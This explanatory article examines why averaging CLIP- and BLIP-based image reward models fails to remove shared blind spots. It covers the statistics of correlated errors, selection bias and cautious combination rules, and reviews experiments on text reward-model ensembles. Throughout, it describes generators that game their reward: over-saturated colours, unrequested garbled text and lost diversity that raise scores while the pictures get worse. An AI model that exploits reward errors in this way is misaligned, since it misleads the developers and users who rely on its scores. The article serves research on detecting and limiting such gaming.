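# Shared blind spots in ensembles of CLIP- and BLIP-based image reward models

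## What image reward models do and why developers average them

An image reward model is a neural network that takes a picture and its text prompt and returns a score meant to predict how people would judge the picture. When asking people would be too slow or expensive, developers of text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion use these scores to compare generators, choose among a generator's outputs and train the generator itself. Every reward model makes mistakes, so developers often combine several into an ensemble, usually by taking a weighted average of their scores. They hope this keeps any one model's mistakes from deciding the result. But many popular reward models start from the same pretrained networks, CLIP and BLIP, and may make the same mistakes.

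### Three ways to use a reward score

Most current generators start with random noise and turn it into a picture, guided by the prompt. Different noise gives a different picture, and some of these pictures are much better than others. The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n, in which the developer generates n pictures for a prompt, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, tried this with n = 100 on a hundred prompts. They varied both the noise and the wording around the prompt, adding phrases such as "award-winning". Human judges preferred the top-scoring picture to a randomly chosen one from the plain prompt 71.4% of the time. Best-of-n does not change the generator, so a user who wants another picture of this quality has to generate a hundred more.

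Reinforcement learning moves that work into training. The generator produces pictures for a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring pictures more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats, often thousands of times. The algorithm needs only a number from the reward model. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a more direct method, which calculated how the score depends on the generator's weights and adjusted the weights along that gradient.

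Gradient ascent on the starting noise leaves the weights alone and looks for better noise, one prompt at a time. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, repeat this update up to 50 times:

ε_new = ε + η · ∇[ R(G(ε, p), p) + K(ε) ]

Here ε is the noise, p the prompt, G the generator and R the reward score. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which a small change to the noise raises the bracketed quantity fastest, and η sets the step size. K keeps the noise close to the magnitude the generator was trained on, since unusual noise can produce unusable pictures. Eyring and colleagues use generators that make a picture in a single step, because gradients tend to explode or vanish when propagated back through dozens of steps. The search takes 20 to 50 seconds per picture.

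Best-of-n selects only from pictures the generator would have made anyway, but reinforcement learning and gradient ascent can reach pictures that ordinary sampling would almost never produce. Reward models' scores have been tested least on these pictures.

### How CLIP and BLIP score a picture

CLIP has two neural networks, called encoders. One turns a picture into a list of numbers (a vector), and the other does the same for a text. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained both encoders on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

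Their training method is contrastive. A batch of N pictures and their N texts has N² possible pairings, of which only N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N real pairs and lowers it for the other N² − N. With a batch size of 32,768, each text has to match its own picture better than 32,767 others. This strongly encourages encoding whatever distinguishes one captioned picture from another, but much more weakly encourages encoding details that captions rarely mention, such as whether a hand has the right number of fingers.

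CLIP encodes the picture and the text separately and compares them only after reducing each to a single vector. BLIP can combine them earlier. In *BLIP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) divide the picture into patches, encode each patch and add cross-attention layers to the text encoder, so that the representation of each word takes in information from the patches. For the prompt "a red hat and a blue coat", the network can combine "red" with the part of the picture that shows the hat. Li and colleagues train this part of BLIP to classify picture-text pairs as matched or unmatched, favouring plausible mismatches so that easy cases do not dominate. They also train BLIP on a contrastive task like CLIP's and on writing captions.

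### From human choices to a score

Neither kind of pretraining involves anyone's opinion of a picture. That comes from preference data: people look at two or more pictures for the same prompt and choose the one they like better. The Bradley-Terry formula connects such choices to scores. If picture A has score s_A and picture B has score s_B, the formula gives the probability that a person chooses A as

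P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Suppose a CLIP-based model gives A a cosine similarity of 0.212 and B one of 0.204. These models multiply the cosine by a learned scale factor. With a factor of 100, the scores are 21.2 and 20.4, and the formula converts the difference of 0.8 into a probability of 0.69 that people choose A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.37. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.17, and training pushes B's score up relative to A's more than twice as hard as it would have pushed in the other direction after a choice of A.

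Xu and colleagues train with this formula directly. Kirstain and colleagues write it as an equivalent softmax over two scores and set the target to one half for each image when a user declares a tie.

The formula depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change the result. The scores of two reward models therefore share no natural zero or unit, and a developer who wants to average them has to choose scales and weights first. The training data record which picture won but not why, so a model can learn to reward any feature that tends to appear in winning pictures, whether or not people cared about it.

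Five scorers come up throughout this subject:

- CLIPScore, which Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed for judging captions, uses no preference data and is simply 2.5 times CLIP's cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero.
- The LAION aesthetic predictor, from the non-profit LAION, is a small network that takes CLIP's picture vector, without the prompt, and predicts how much people would like the picture on a scale from 1 to 10.
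- PickScore is the CLIP model that Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned on choices by users of a public web app, who judged pictures for prompts they had written themselves.
- HPSv2 is a CLIP model that Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, fine-tuned on a collection of 798,090 choices by paid annotators.
- ImageReward, by Xu and colleagues, adds a small scoring network to BLIP's combined picture and text features and learns from about 137,000 comparisons.

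Their accuracy is respectable compared with the rate at which people agree with each other, which is not high. On the test set of Wu and colleagues, HPSv2 scored the annotators' preferred picture higher in 83.3% of pairs, while two individual annotators agreed with each other in 78.1%. The HPSv2 figure is somewhat inflated because Wu and colleagues tuned the model's training settings on the same test set. On ImageReward's test set, HPSv2 reached 65.7%, against 65.3% agreement between individuals. So even a good reward model contradicts the recorded human choice in about a sixth to a third of pairs. Some of these disagreements reflect ordinary differences in taste, and the rest are errors that a generator can learn to exploit.

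### Reward hacking and two kinds of blind spot

Reward hacking means raising the reward score by exploiting the reward model's errors without improving the picture. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes the symptom as scores going up while people judge the pictures to be worse.

Over-saturated colour is the standard example of reward hacking. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro with HPSv2 as its only reward. The HPSv2 and LAION aesthetic scores both rose, but the pictures developed vibrant backgrounds and unrealistically strong colours, and measures of how well they matched the prompt fell. The preference data probably explains this. Kirstain and colleagues note that people typically prefer more vivid pictures, so among ordinary pictures, vividness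 predicts fairly well which one people will choose. Reinforcement learning then pushes the generator far beyond the range of vividness where this holds.

The problem extends beyond colour. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, point to a loss of diversity, where the generator's pictures grow more alike. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports an audit of 205 failures from a generator trained on a preference reward together with rewards for following the prompt. Two patterns recurred: the generator added unrequested garbled text, for instance on a napkin, and it drifted towards cinematic photorealism when the prompt asked for another style.

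Such failures come from blind spots, which are features of pictures that matter to people but that a reward model either does not detect or scores in the wrong direction. Hong and colleagues ran a test that helps to separate these two cases. They assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each pair for a single prompt, in which one picture was sound and the other had visible structural flaws such as distorted objects, and counted how often each reward model scored the sound picture higher. They tested three of the scorers above, along with Grounding DINO (an object detector), ORM (a fine-tuned vision-language model, which is a large language model that also takes images as input) and MANIQA (a network for rating image quality).

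| Reward model | Sound picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 |

Grounding DINO and ORM mostly failed to register the flaws, giving exact ties on about seven pairs in ten. A model with finely graded scores almost never produces a tie, so the same failure would look like random guessing. In 202 fair coin tosses, the number of heads falls within about 14 of 101 roughly 95% of the time. HPSv2's 108 is well inside that range, though its near-even split could also arise if some kinds of flaw lower its score and others raise it. The LAION predictor and MANIQA fall outside the range on the wrong side, which suggests that they score such flaws in the wrong direction. However, this tendency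 is modest and comes from one small set of pictures.

If a reward model misses a flaw, the flaw doesn't lower the score, so it can appear in a generator's images as a side effect of whatever else raises the score. If the model rewards the flaw, training will push the generator to produce it. In an ensemble, the other members' scores can still penalize a flaw that one member misses, but they have to outweigh the score of a member that rewards it.

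### The case for averaging, and the objection

Eyring and colleagues add up several rewards in ReNO and give the usual reason: the reward models were trained on different prompts and preference data, so each should make up for some of the others' weaknesses. If only one model overrates vivid colour, a generator that increases saturation raises the average score only through that model's share. If another model scores saturated images lower, the average may not rise at all.

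There is evidence that ensemble members differ. Wu and colleagues found that ImageReward was more accurate than PickScore on ImageReward's own test set (65.1% against 62.9%) but less accurate on Wu and colleagues' test set (74.0% against 79.8%). Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often selected more attractive pictures than plain CLIP did, sometimes at the expense of matching the prompt, so the two can correct each other. Some flaws also seem to come from a particular group of raters. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) ran the LAION predictor on a large collection of paintings, and none of the 4,968 abstract works reached a score of 6. They connect the predictor's bias toward realism with its training data, which consist largely of photographs and of ratings by photographers and AI enthusiasts. A reward model trained on other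 people's choices would not necessarily share that bias.

Averaging helps only if the members' flaws differ, and different preference data do not guarantee that. Hong and colleagues found that adding Grounding DINO to HPSv2 made training steadier but left the over-saturated colours in place. An object detector checks whether the right things are in the picture, so it did little to offset HPSv2's error. That ensemble paired two very different models, but PickScore, HPSv2, CLIPScore and the LAION predictor all use some version of CLIP, and ImageReward uses BLIP, which was also trained on pictures and captions from the web. If pretraining left a feature such as the shape of a hand poorly encoded, several members may share that weakness, and comparatively brief fine-tuning may not correct it. Preference data can also cause a shared error if annotators across datasets favour vivid pictures. The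 members would then overrate the same picture, their average would overrate it just as much, and their close agreement would make the score look trustworthy.

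## Working out what averaging can and cannot remove

Some simple algebra shows how much of the members' error averaging removes and how much it leaves in place. Suppose the developer has put all the scores on a common scale, so that a given improvement in quality raises every member's score by the same amount. Member j's score for a picture is then

r_j = q + c + u_j

Here q is the picture's true quality, meaning how much people would like it on average for this prompt. The shared error c is the same for every member, and the independent error u_j belongs to member j alone. Both errors vary from picture to picture and average to zero over many pictures.

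### The effective number of members

The average of J members' scores is q + c + ū, where q is quality, c is the shared error, and ū is the mean of the J independent errors. Averaging leaves q and c unchanged but partly cancels the independent errors. If those errors are unrelated to each other and to c, their mean has 1/J of the variance of a single one.

Let σ² be the variance of one member's total error and ρ the error correlation between two members. Two members have only c in common, so c has variance ρσ² and each u_j has the remaining (1 − ρ)σ². The error of the average therefore has variance

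ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

The formula is standard for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. *Random Forests* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, 2009) gives the left-hand form and notes that an average of such trees has the same bias as a single tree. A Carnegie Mellon University statistics lecture derives the right-hand form and shows that it also holds when some pairs of members correlate more strongly than others, if ρ is the average correlation over all pairs. As J grows, the variance falls towards ρσ² but never below it.

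With J fully independent members the variance would be σ²/J. The effective number of members is the number of independent members that would give the variance the ensemble actually has:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

If four members each have error variance σ² and every pair has an error correlation of 0.6, the variance of their average error is σ²(0.25 + 0.45) = 0.70σ², compared with 0.25σ² for four independent members. The effective number of independent members is 4/2.8, or about 1.43. Adding more members with the same correlation can never raise this number past 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

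| Error correlation | 2 members | 4 members | 8 members | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 3.33 | 5.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.43 | 1.82 | 2.11 | 2.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.43 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.21 | 1.25 |

Averaging four members with a correlation of 0.4 reduces error more than averaging any number with a correlation of 0.6, so a developer usually gains more from finding a less correlated member than from adding several similar ones. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) works out how much dependent information sources can contribute in general and finds that the limits tend to be very low.

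Measurements on language models give an idea of realistic values. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applies the same formula to language models that judge other models' answers. Ten judges with an average error correlation of 0.21 counted as 3.5 independent judges. Three much more accurate judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.56 and counted as 1.41.

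The effective number also depends on which error one measures. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 language models label sentence pairs that many people had already labelled. When they counted only whether each judge gave the standard answer, the panel was worth about two votes. When they measured how closely the panel's mix of labels matched the human mix, it was worth between 2.3 and 3.75 human labels, depending on the task. A third measure, the variety in the judges' errors, gave 4.2 to 6.5, but greater variety did not guarantee a more accurate average. For a reward ensemble, the relevant measure is the variance of the average's error, because a generator that optimises the average can exploit only the error that remains in it.

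An ensemble can have an effective number above 1 and still do worse than its best member. Suppose two members' errors have standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.6. Their average has an error variance of (1 + 4 + 2.4)/4 = 1.85, which is worse than the better member's 1.0. The effective number is still 1.35, because it is the members' average variance, 2.5, divided by the ensemble's 1.85.

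### Why selection makes the remaining error worse

The shared and independent errors average zero over all pictures, but keeping only the highest-scoring picture favours those that the ensemble overrates, because a high score can come from a large positive error as well as from high quality. The largest error tends to grow with the number of pictures a developer can choose from.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, connected this effect to the variance formula. Let v be the variance of the average's error and z_1, …, z_K its errors on K pictures for one prompt. They assume that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance v, or more exactly that the expected value of exp(λz) is at most exp(λ²v/2) for every λ. For any positive λ, the exponential of the largest λz is at most the sum of all K exponentials, which gives

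E[max z] ≤ (ln K)/λ + λv/2

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln K / v), where it equals √(2v ln K). Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, gives the same bound for normal errors and notes that the errors need not be independent. This matters here because pictures for one prompt often resemble each other.

At K = 64 the bound is 2.88σ for a single member. Averaging four members with a correlation of 0.6 reduces it only to 2.41σ, while averaging four independent members would reduce it to 1.44σ. A single member would have the same bound as the four correlated members if it chose from about 18 pictures, and the same bound as the four independent members if it chose from about 3.

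These figures are upper bounds, and the actual errors are usually smaller. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the expected maximum of independent normal values, which comes to 2.34σ at K = 64. The gap between the bound and the expected maximum is wider for small K. At K = 4, the bound is 1.67σ and the expected maximum is 1.03σ (Hu and Tang, 2026, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*).

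The selected picture's score typically overstates its quality by even less than 2.34σ, because the picture with the largest error need not have the highest score. Hu and Tang studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best, and their formula for the best of K noisy candidates applies here. If quality is normally distributed with variance s², and m is the expected maximum of K standard normal values, then on average the selected picture's score overstates its quality by m·v/√(s² + v), and its quality exceeds that of a random picture by m·s²/√(s² + v). The last two rows of the table use these formulas with s = σ, so the standard deviation of quality across pictures equals that of one member's error. All values except those in the first row are in units of σ.

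| Selection from 64 pictures | One member | Four members, ρ = 0.6 | Four independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error variance of the average (in σ²) | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Upper bound on the expected largest error | 2.88 | 2.41 | 1.44 |
| Expected largest error, normal distribution | 2.34 | 1.96 | 1.17 |
| Expected overstatement of the selected picture | 1.66 | 1.26 | 0.52 |
| Expected gain in quality over a random picture | 1.66 | 1.80 | 2.09 |

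A perfect scorer would gain 2.34σ in quality. The four correlated members close about a fifth of the gap between a single member and that maximum, while four independent members would close nearly two thirds. Overstatement falls faster than quality rises, so a drop in an ensemble's inflated scores does not imply an equally large improvement in the pictures.

An error that shifts every candidate's score equally does not affect selection. For example, a reward model might score every landscape picture half a point too high. If all 64 candidates are for the same landscape prompt, the same picture still wins. Gradient ascent on the noise for that prompt is also unaffected, because a constant has a gradient of zero. The offset matters only when the developer compares scores across prompts, for instance by discarding every picture below a fixed threshold. But an error that adds half a point to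 only the more vivid pictures among the 64 can change the winner. The ρ in the formulas should therefore describe errors among pictures for the same prompt. Pooling many prompts would mix in offsets, which could make the members' errors look more or less correlated than they are within a prompt.

The bound also assumes that the error distribution stays the same during the search. Best-of-n sampling from an unchanged generator can satisfy this. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches that use earlier scores to propose new candidates, but only if the errors still average zero and stay within the same limits given all earlier candidates and scores. Reinforcement learning can break that condition by moving the generator towards pictures on which the reward models are much less accurate.

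### What disagreement cannot show

It is tempting to use disagreement as a warning sign, since it costs nothing beyond the scores themselves. Subtract the average score from member j's score, and what remains is u_j − ū. Quality has cancelled, and so has the shared error. Measured as the average squared deviation from the mean score, disagreement has an expected value of

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

For the four members with a correlation of 0.6, the disagreement is 0.30σ² and the variance of the average's error is 0.70σ². These add up to σ², the error variance of a single member. So for a given σ², a higher correlation lowers disagreement and raises the ensemble's error.

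This is a case of a general identity from Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), which *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) restates. The squared error of an average equals the members' average squared error minus their disagreement. We can compute the disagreement from the scores alone, but we need the right answer to compute the members' average error. High disagreement may mean that the members' errors cancel well, or that the members are inaccurate.

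Afrin and Shihab prove that no other statistic computed from the scores can separate shared error from true quality either. Let h be any function of the prompt and picture that averages zero over the pictures for each prompt. Each score is the sum of true quality and a member's error, so adding h to the quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged.

Suppose h measures how vivid a picture is. People might like vivid pictures as much as the members' scores imply, or they might be indifferent to vividness while every member overrates it. The scores, their average and the disagreement between members would be the same in both cases. We can distinguish these cases only with information from outside the ensemble, such as human judgements of the pictures, or with an assumption about what errors are possible.

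Two popular alternatives to the mean are meant to make an ensemble more cautious. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes one that takes the lowest member's score and another that subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean. Coste and colleagues use a multiple of the variance as the penalty, while Afrin and Shihab use the standard deviation. Coste and colleagues note that the minimum protects against exploitation as long as at least one member does not overestimate the reward. The table applies both rules to four invented pictures for one prompt, with a penalty of one standard deviation.

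| Picture | True quality | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: members nearly right | 1.0 | 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| B: one member overrates it | 0.5 | 3.3, 0.6, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.15 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| C: all members overrate it | 0.5 | 1.5, 1.2, 1.4, 1.1 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| D: members disagree about it | 1.4 | 2.2, 1.0, 1.6, 0.8 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

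Both cautious rules correctly rank A above B, which the mean fails to do. But C still beats A under all three rules, even though A is twice as good. C's scores are exactly as close together as A's, so a penalty on disagreement lowers both equally. The mean selects D, the best picture, but both cautious rules prefer C because the members agree about C. A cautious rule can therefore make a shared blind spot more harmful by penalising good pictures on which members differ.

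If every member's score contains the same additive error c, then so do the minimum, the median and any weighted average whose weights add up to one. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean doesn't remove c either, because shifting all scores by the same amount doesn't change their spread. Reweighting can help only if some members have less of the error than others. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found reward hacks that ensembles of real reward models did not prevent.

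### Outside judgements have errors too

Measuring shared error requires an outside reference for quality, in practice human judgements or another model. Each member's measured error is its score minus the reference. Noise in the reference shifts every member's measured error by the same amount, so it looks exactly like shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that if the noise is independent of the members' errors and has variance τ², it adds τ² to the measured variance of the average's error and leaves disagreement among members unchanged.

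Noise in the reference can badly distort the ensemble's effective number of members. If four members have independent errors of variance 1, and the reference noise also has variance 1, each measured error has variance 2 and any two have covariance 1. The members therefore appear to have an error correlation of 0.5, which gives an effective number of 1.6 instead of the true value of 4.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) illustrates the difficulty on real data by comparing three language-model judges with users' votes between pairs of answers. In the 2,351 comparisons where every judge picked a winner, all three disagreed with the user's vote 15.8% of the time. The expected rate would be 3.5% if their disagreements with the votes were independent. But each comparison had only one human vote. If the user chose an answer that most people would think worse, all competent judges would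 disagree with the vote without sharing any error. When the study compared whole systems, which largely averaged out the noise in single votes, the judges shared a wrong conclusion about only one of 23 pairs of systems.

A little noise in the reference labels may do no harm. When Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped between 1% and 10% of their reference labels, the average error correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. Single votes on pictures are probably noisier than that. If every pair had one picture that most people prefer, and all annotators went against the majority independently and equally often, the agreement rates given earlier for the HPSv2 and ImageReward test sets (78.1% and 65.3%) would mean a single vote is wrong in about 12% and 22% of pairs, respectively.

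The developer can remove the distortion by using two references whose noise is independent. The developer measures each member's errors once against each reference and calculates the covariance between the two sets of measurements. Because the noises are independent, their contribution to the covariance averages out. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, where the true variance was 0.625, a single reference with noise of variance 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, and the two-reference method gave 0.623. For images, two separate groups of annotators could serve as the references, provided the groups do not make the same mistakes.

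A reference that shares the members' errors causes the opposite problem. If a developer checks four CLIP-based members against a fifth CLIP-based model that makes exactly the same shared error, the subtraction removes c, and four members with a correlation of 0.6 appear fully independent. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) gives a method for estimating how far references share the judges' errors. The method needs at least two judges and two references, and it assumes that a single common factor accounts for all shared error. It counts any additional error that affects every judge and reference equally as quality, because that error can't be detected from their variances and correlations. Both real panels Sunkavalli tested also failed the check that is supposed to precede the estimate. Using a reference with a different origin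 is therefore safer than correcting for a related one.

### Afrin and Shihab's tests on language models

Afrin and Shihab first checked their theory in simulations with 120 combinations of ensemble size, error correlation and number of candidates, each with 50,000 simulated prompts. No average exceeded its bound. The largest error reached at most 79% of its bound, and the selected answer's overstatement reached at most 56% of its own. They also derived an upper bound of 2√(2v ln K) on the quality lost relative to the best available candidate. The simulated loss never exceeded 12% of that bound, so it is much too loose to predict how much quality a developer will lose.

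They then tested real reward models for text. The ensembles drew on five models from three families (three versions of DeBERTa, one Gemma and one Mistral). A separate Llama-based reward model served as the reference, and two small language models generated up to 32 answers for each of 200 test prompts. An ensemble of four members from all three families had an effective number of 1.56 with one generator and 1.49 with the other, implying an average error correlation between 0.5 and 0.6. It overstated the selected answer by 0.80 and 0.69, compared with 1.19 and 1.27 for a single DeBERTa model. The loss of quality relative to the best candidate fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

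The value of about 1.5 could be too low because of noise in the Llama-based reference, or too high because of errors the reference shares with the members. Afrin and Shihab had good reason to worry about the reference. In a separate comparison, scores from Llama-based and Mistral-based reward models had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the two tended to rank answers in opposite orders. Judging pictures is closer to the open-ended case because there is no answer key. The audit also tested only one four-member ensemble, and its two-member ensembles were all pairs of DeBERTa models, so it cannot show whether mixing model families helps.

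A further test avoided this difficulty by using grade-school mathematics problems, where quality means an exact match with the known answer. Afrin and Shihab tried all 31 possible ensembles of the five reward models on 320 problems, with up to 32 answers each, and kept 120 problems for the final comparison. The full ensemble selected a correct answer on about 3 more problems in 100 than its members did on average (a difference of 0.028, 95% interval 0.003 to 0.058). It also reduced the overstatement of the selected answer by 0.107 (interval 0.080 to 0.139).

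With 32 candidates per problem, selecting by the plain mean of all five reward models gave a correct answer on 10.0% of the test problems, while a perfect selector would have reached 36.7%. The reward model that had looked best in advance reached 7.5%, but the interval for its difference from the mean includes zero. So do the intervals for every other combination rule tested: the minimum, a penalty for disagreement, weights based on the measured error covariances, and a method designed to model shared errors explicitly. The covariance-based weights, for example, scored 0.8 percentage points above the mean, with an interval from −1.7 to 4.2. The rules may still differ, because the test was too small to detect modest differences. The single generator solved only 3% of the items, so most problems had no correct answer to select.

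In a pilot with three pairs of training runs, Afrin and Shihab trained a language model on either the prompts where the judges disagreed most or random prompts. According to a separate judge, quality was 0.023 higher with the high-disagreement prompts, but the interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069, so it is unclear whether the selection helped. They also tried to use measured error variance to guarantee a limit on the selected answer's error. Because they measured the variance on only 80 problems, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, compared with a typical variance estimate of 0.017. The guaranteed limit was therefore never tighter than the limits already set by the scoring scale, and they estimate that a useful guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs of answers.

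## What language-model ensembles showed about members failing together

Much of the controlled evidence on whether ensemble members fail together comes from text reward models, which score answers or summaries instead of pictures. Developers usually build one by fine-tuning a pretrained language model on human choices, much as Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to make PickScore. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups trained ensembles of these models. The most careful experiments changed one thing the members shared and kept the rest fixed.

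### Early results pointed both ways

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, wanted to save annotators' time by asking them only about the comparisons on which an ensemble's members disagreed most, from which the reward model should learn most. All members started from the same pretrained language model, a small version of DeepMind's Gopher, with a new random final layer. Each then trained on its own random half of the labelled comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. After 4,096 labels, choosing comparisons by disagreement had not produced a significantly more accurate reward model than choosing them at random.

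To find out why, Gleave and Irving checked whether disagreement tracked error. They trained one reward model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth, then trained ensembles on part of the data, relabelled by this model. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42, which accounts for roughly 13% of the variation in error. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs little preference data because it stays close to the pretrained model, which also keeps the members alike. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several smaller models instead, but did not try it.

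A year later, Coste and colleagues had more encouraging results on reward hacking. In place of human annotators, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to label the training comparisons and as the measure of true quality. The five members of each ensemble shared their pretraining and preference data and differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. In some runs, they made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among annotators.

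In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved final quality over single reward models by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, however, selecting by the mean score eventually made the answers worse. The two more cautious rules, the minimum score and the mean with a penalty for disagreement, avoided this. In reinforcement learning, these two rules reduced reward hacking but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the generator moves away from its starting point. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which considerably reduced quality.

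The members' disagreement helps explain why caution worked. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when the generator trained on the members' mean score, but only about 20% with the disagreement penalty. When trained on the mean, the generator had evidently found answers that only some members overrated, and a cautious rule can catch such independent errors.

But the set-up excluded bias in human labels, an important source of shared error. Annotators who favour long answers or vivid pictures can push every member in the same wrong direction. In this experiment, the 7-billion-parameter labelling model defined quality, so anything it favoured counted as an improvement, and its labels were wrong only where they had been randomly flipped.

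### Separating pretraining from fine-tuning

*Helping or Herding?* used human preference data to test the suspicion about shared pretraining directly. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five versions differed only in their random seed, which determined their initial weights and which part of a large web-text collection they saw. For each task, they then fine-tuned every version five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. From these they could build ensembles of five whose members either all shared one pretraining run or each came from a different one.

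The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles faithfully. For the first two, Bradley-Terry training allows arbitrary constants in each model's scores, which would have made the minimum and median across models meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. The same problem arises when taking the minimum of several image reward models' scores.

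On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two of these models ranked the same 64 summaries, they put the same one first only 43% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 26% of the time if they did not, compared with 1.6% by chance.

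Models with the same pretraining also repeated more of each other's errors. The summary a model picked as best scored 2.21 points above an average one when scored by that model, 1.96 when scored by other models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining. Rescoring with a differently pretrained model thus removed about twice as much of the apparent gain as rescoring with a model that had the same pretraining.

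This carried over to the quality of the selected answers. The table shows how often a larger T5 reward model rated the answer with the highest mean score above an ordinary answer from the same generator.

| Task and size of reward model | Single model | Five members, same pretraining | Five members, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64: 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
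| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant answers, best of 32: 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Different pretraining helped in every row, but the gains were moderate. On Reddit summaries, a single 3-billion-parameter model did about as well as five differently pretrained models of 770 million parameters. On assistant answers, the five smaller models did slightly better. The combination rule mattered less than in the experiments of Coste and colleagues, and the mean was usually the best rule or close to it. For the largest differently pretrained ensemble on Reddit summaries, the mean reached 90.0% and the minimum 88.3%.

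The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the members, so it might have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on this data, to compare the answers from the largest reward models. In these comparisons, ensembles again did better than single models, and different pretraining again helped with Reddit summaries. On assistant answers, there was no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble in best-of-n.

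Reinforcement learning exposed the weaker ensembles more clearly. With the smallest reward models on the assistant task, Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025, which let the generator move further from its starting point. The average score that the larger T5 model gave the resulting answers fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model and from 1.50 to 0.04 with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining. With an ensemble whose members had different pretraining, it fell only from 1.75 to 1.22. At the two larger reward-model sizes, the T5 scores showed no such decline for differently pretrained ensembles. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more reward hacking than evaluation with the T5 model, so an evaluator that shares the members' preference data can make an ensemble look safer than it is.

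### Failures that ensembles rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at how training against ensembles of differently pretrained 770-million-parameter models affected the generators' writing, and found five changes the ensembles had failed to prevent.

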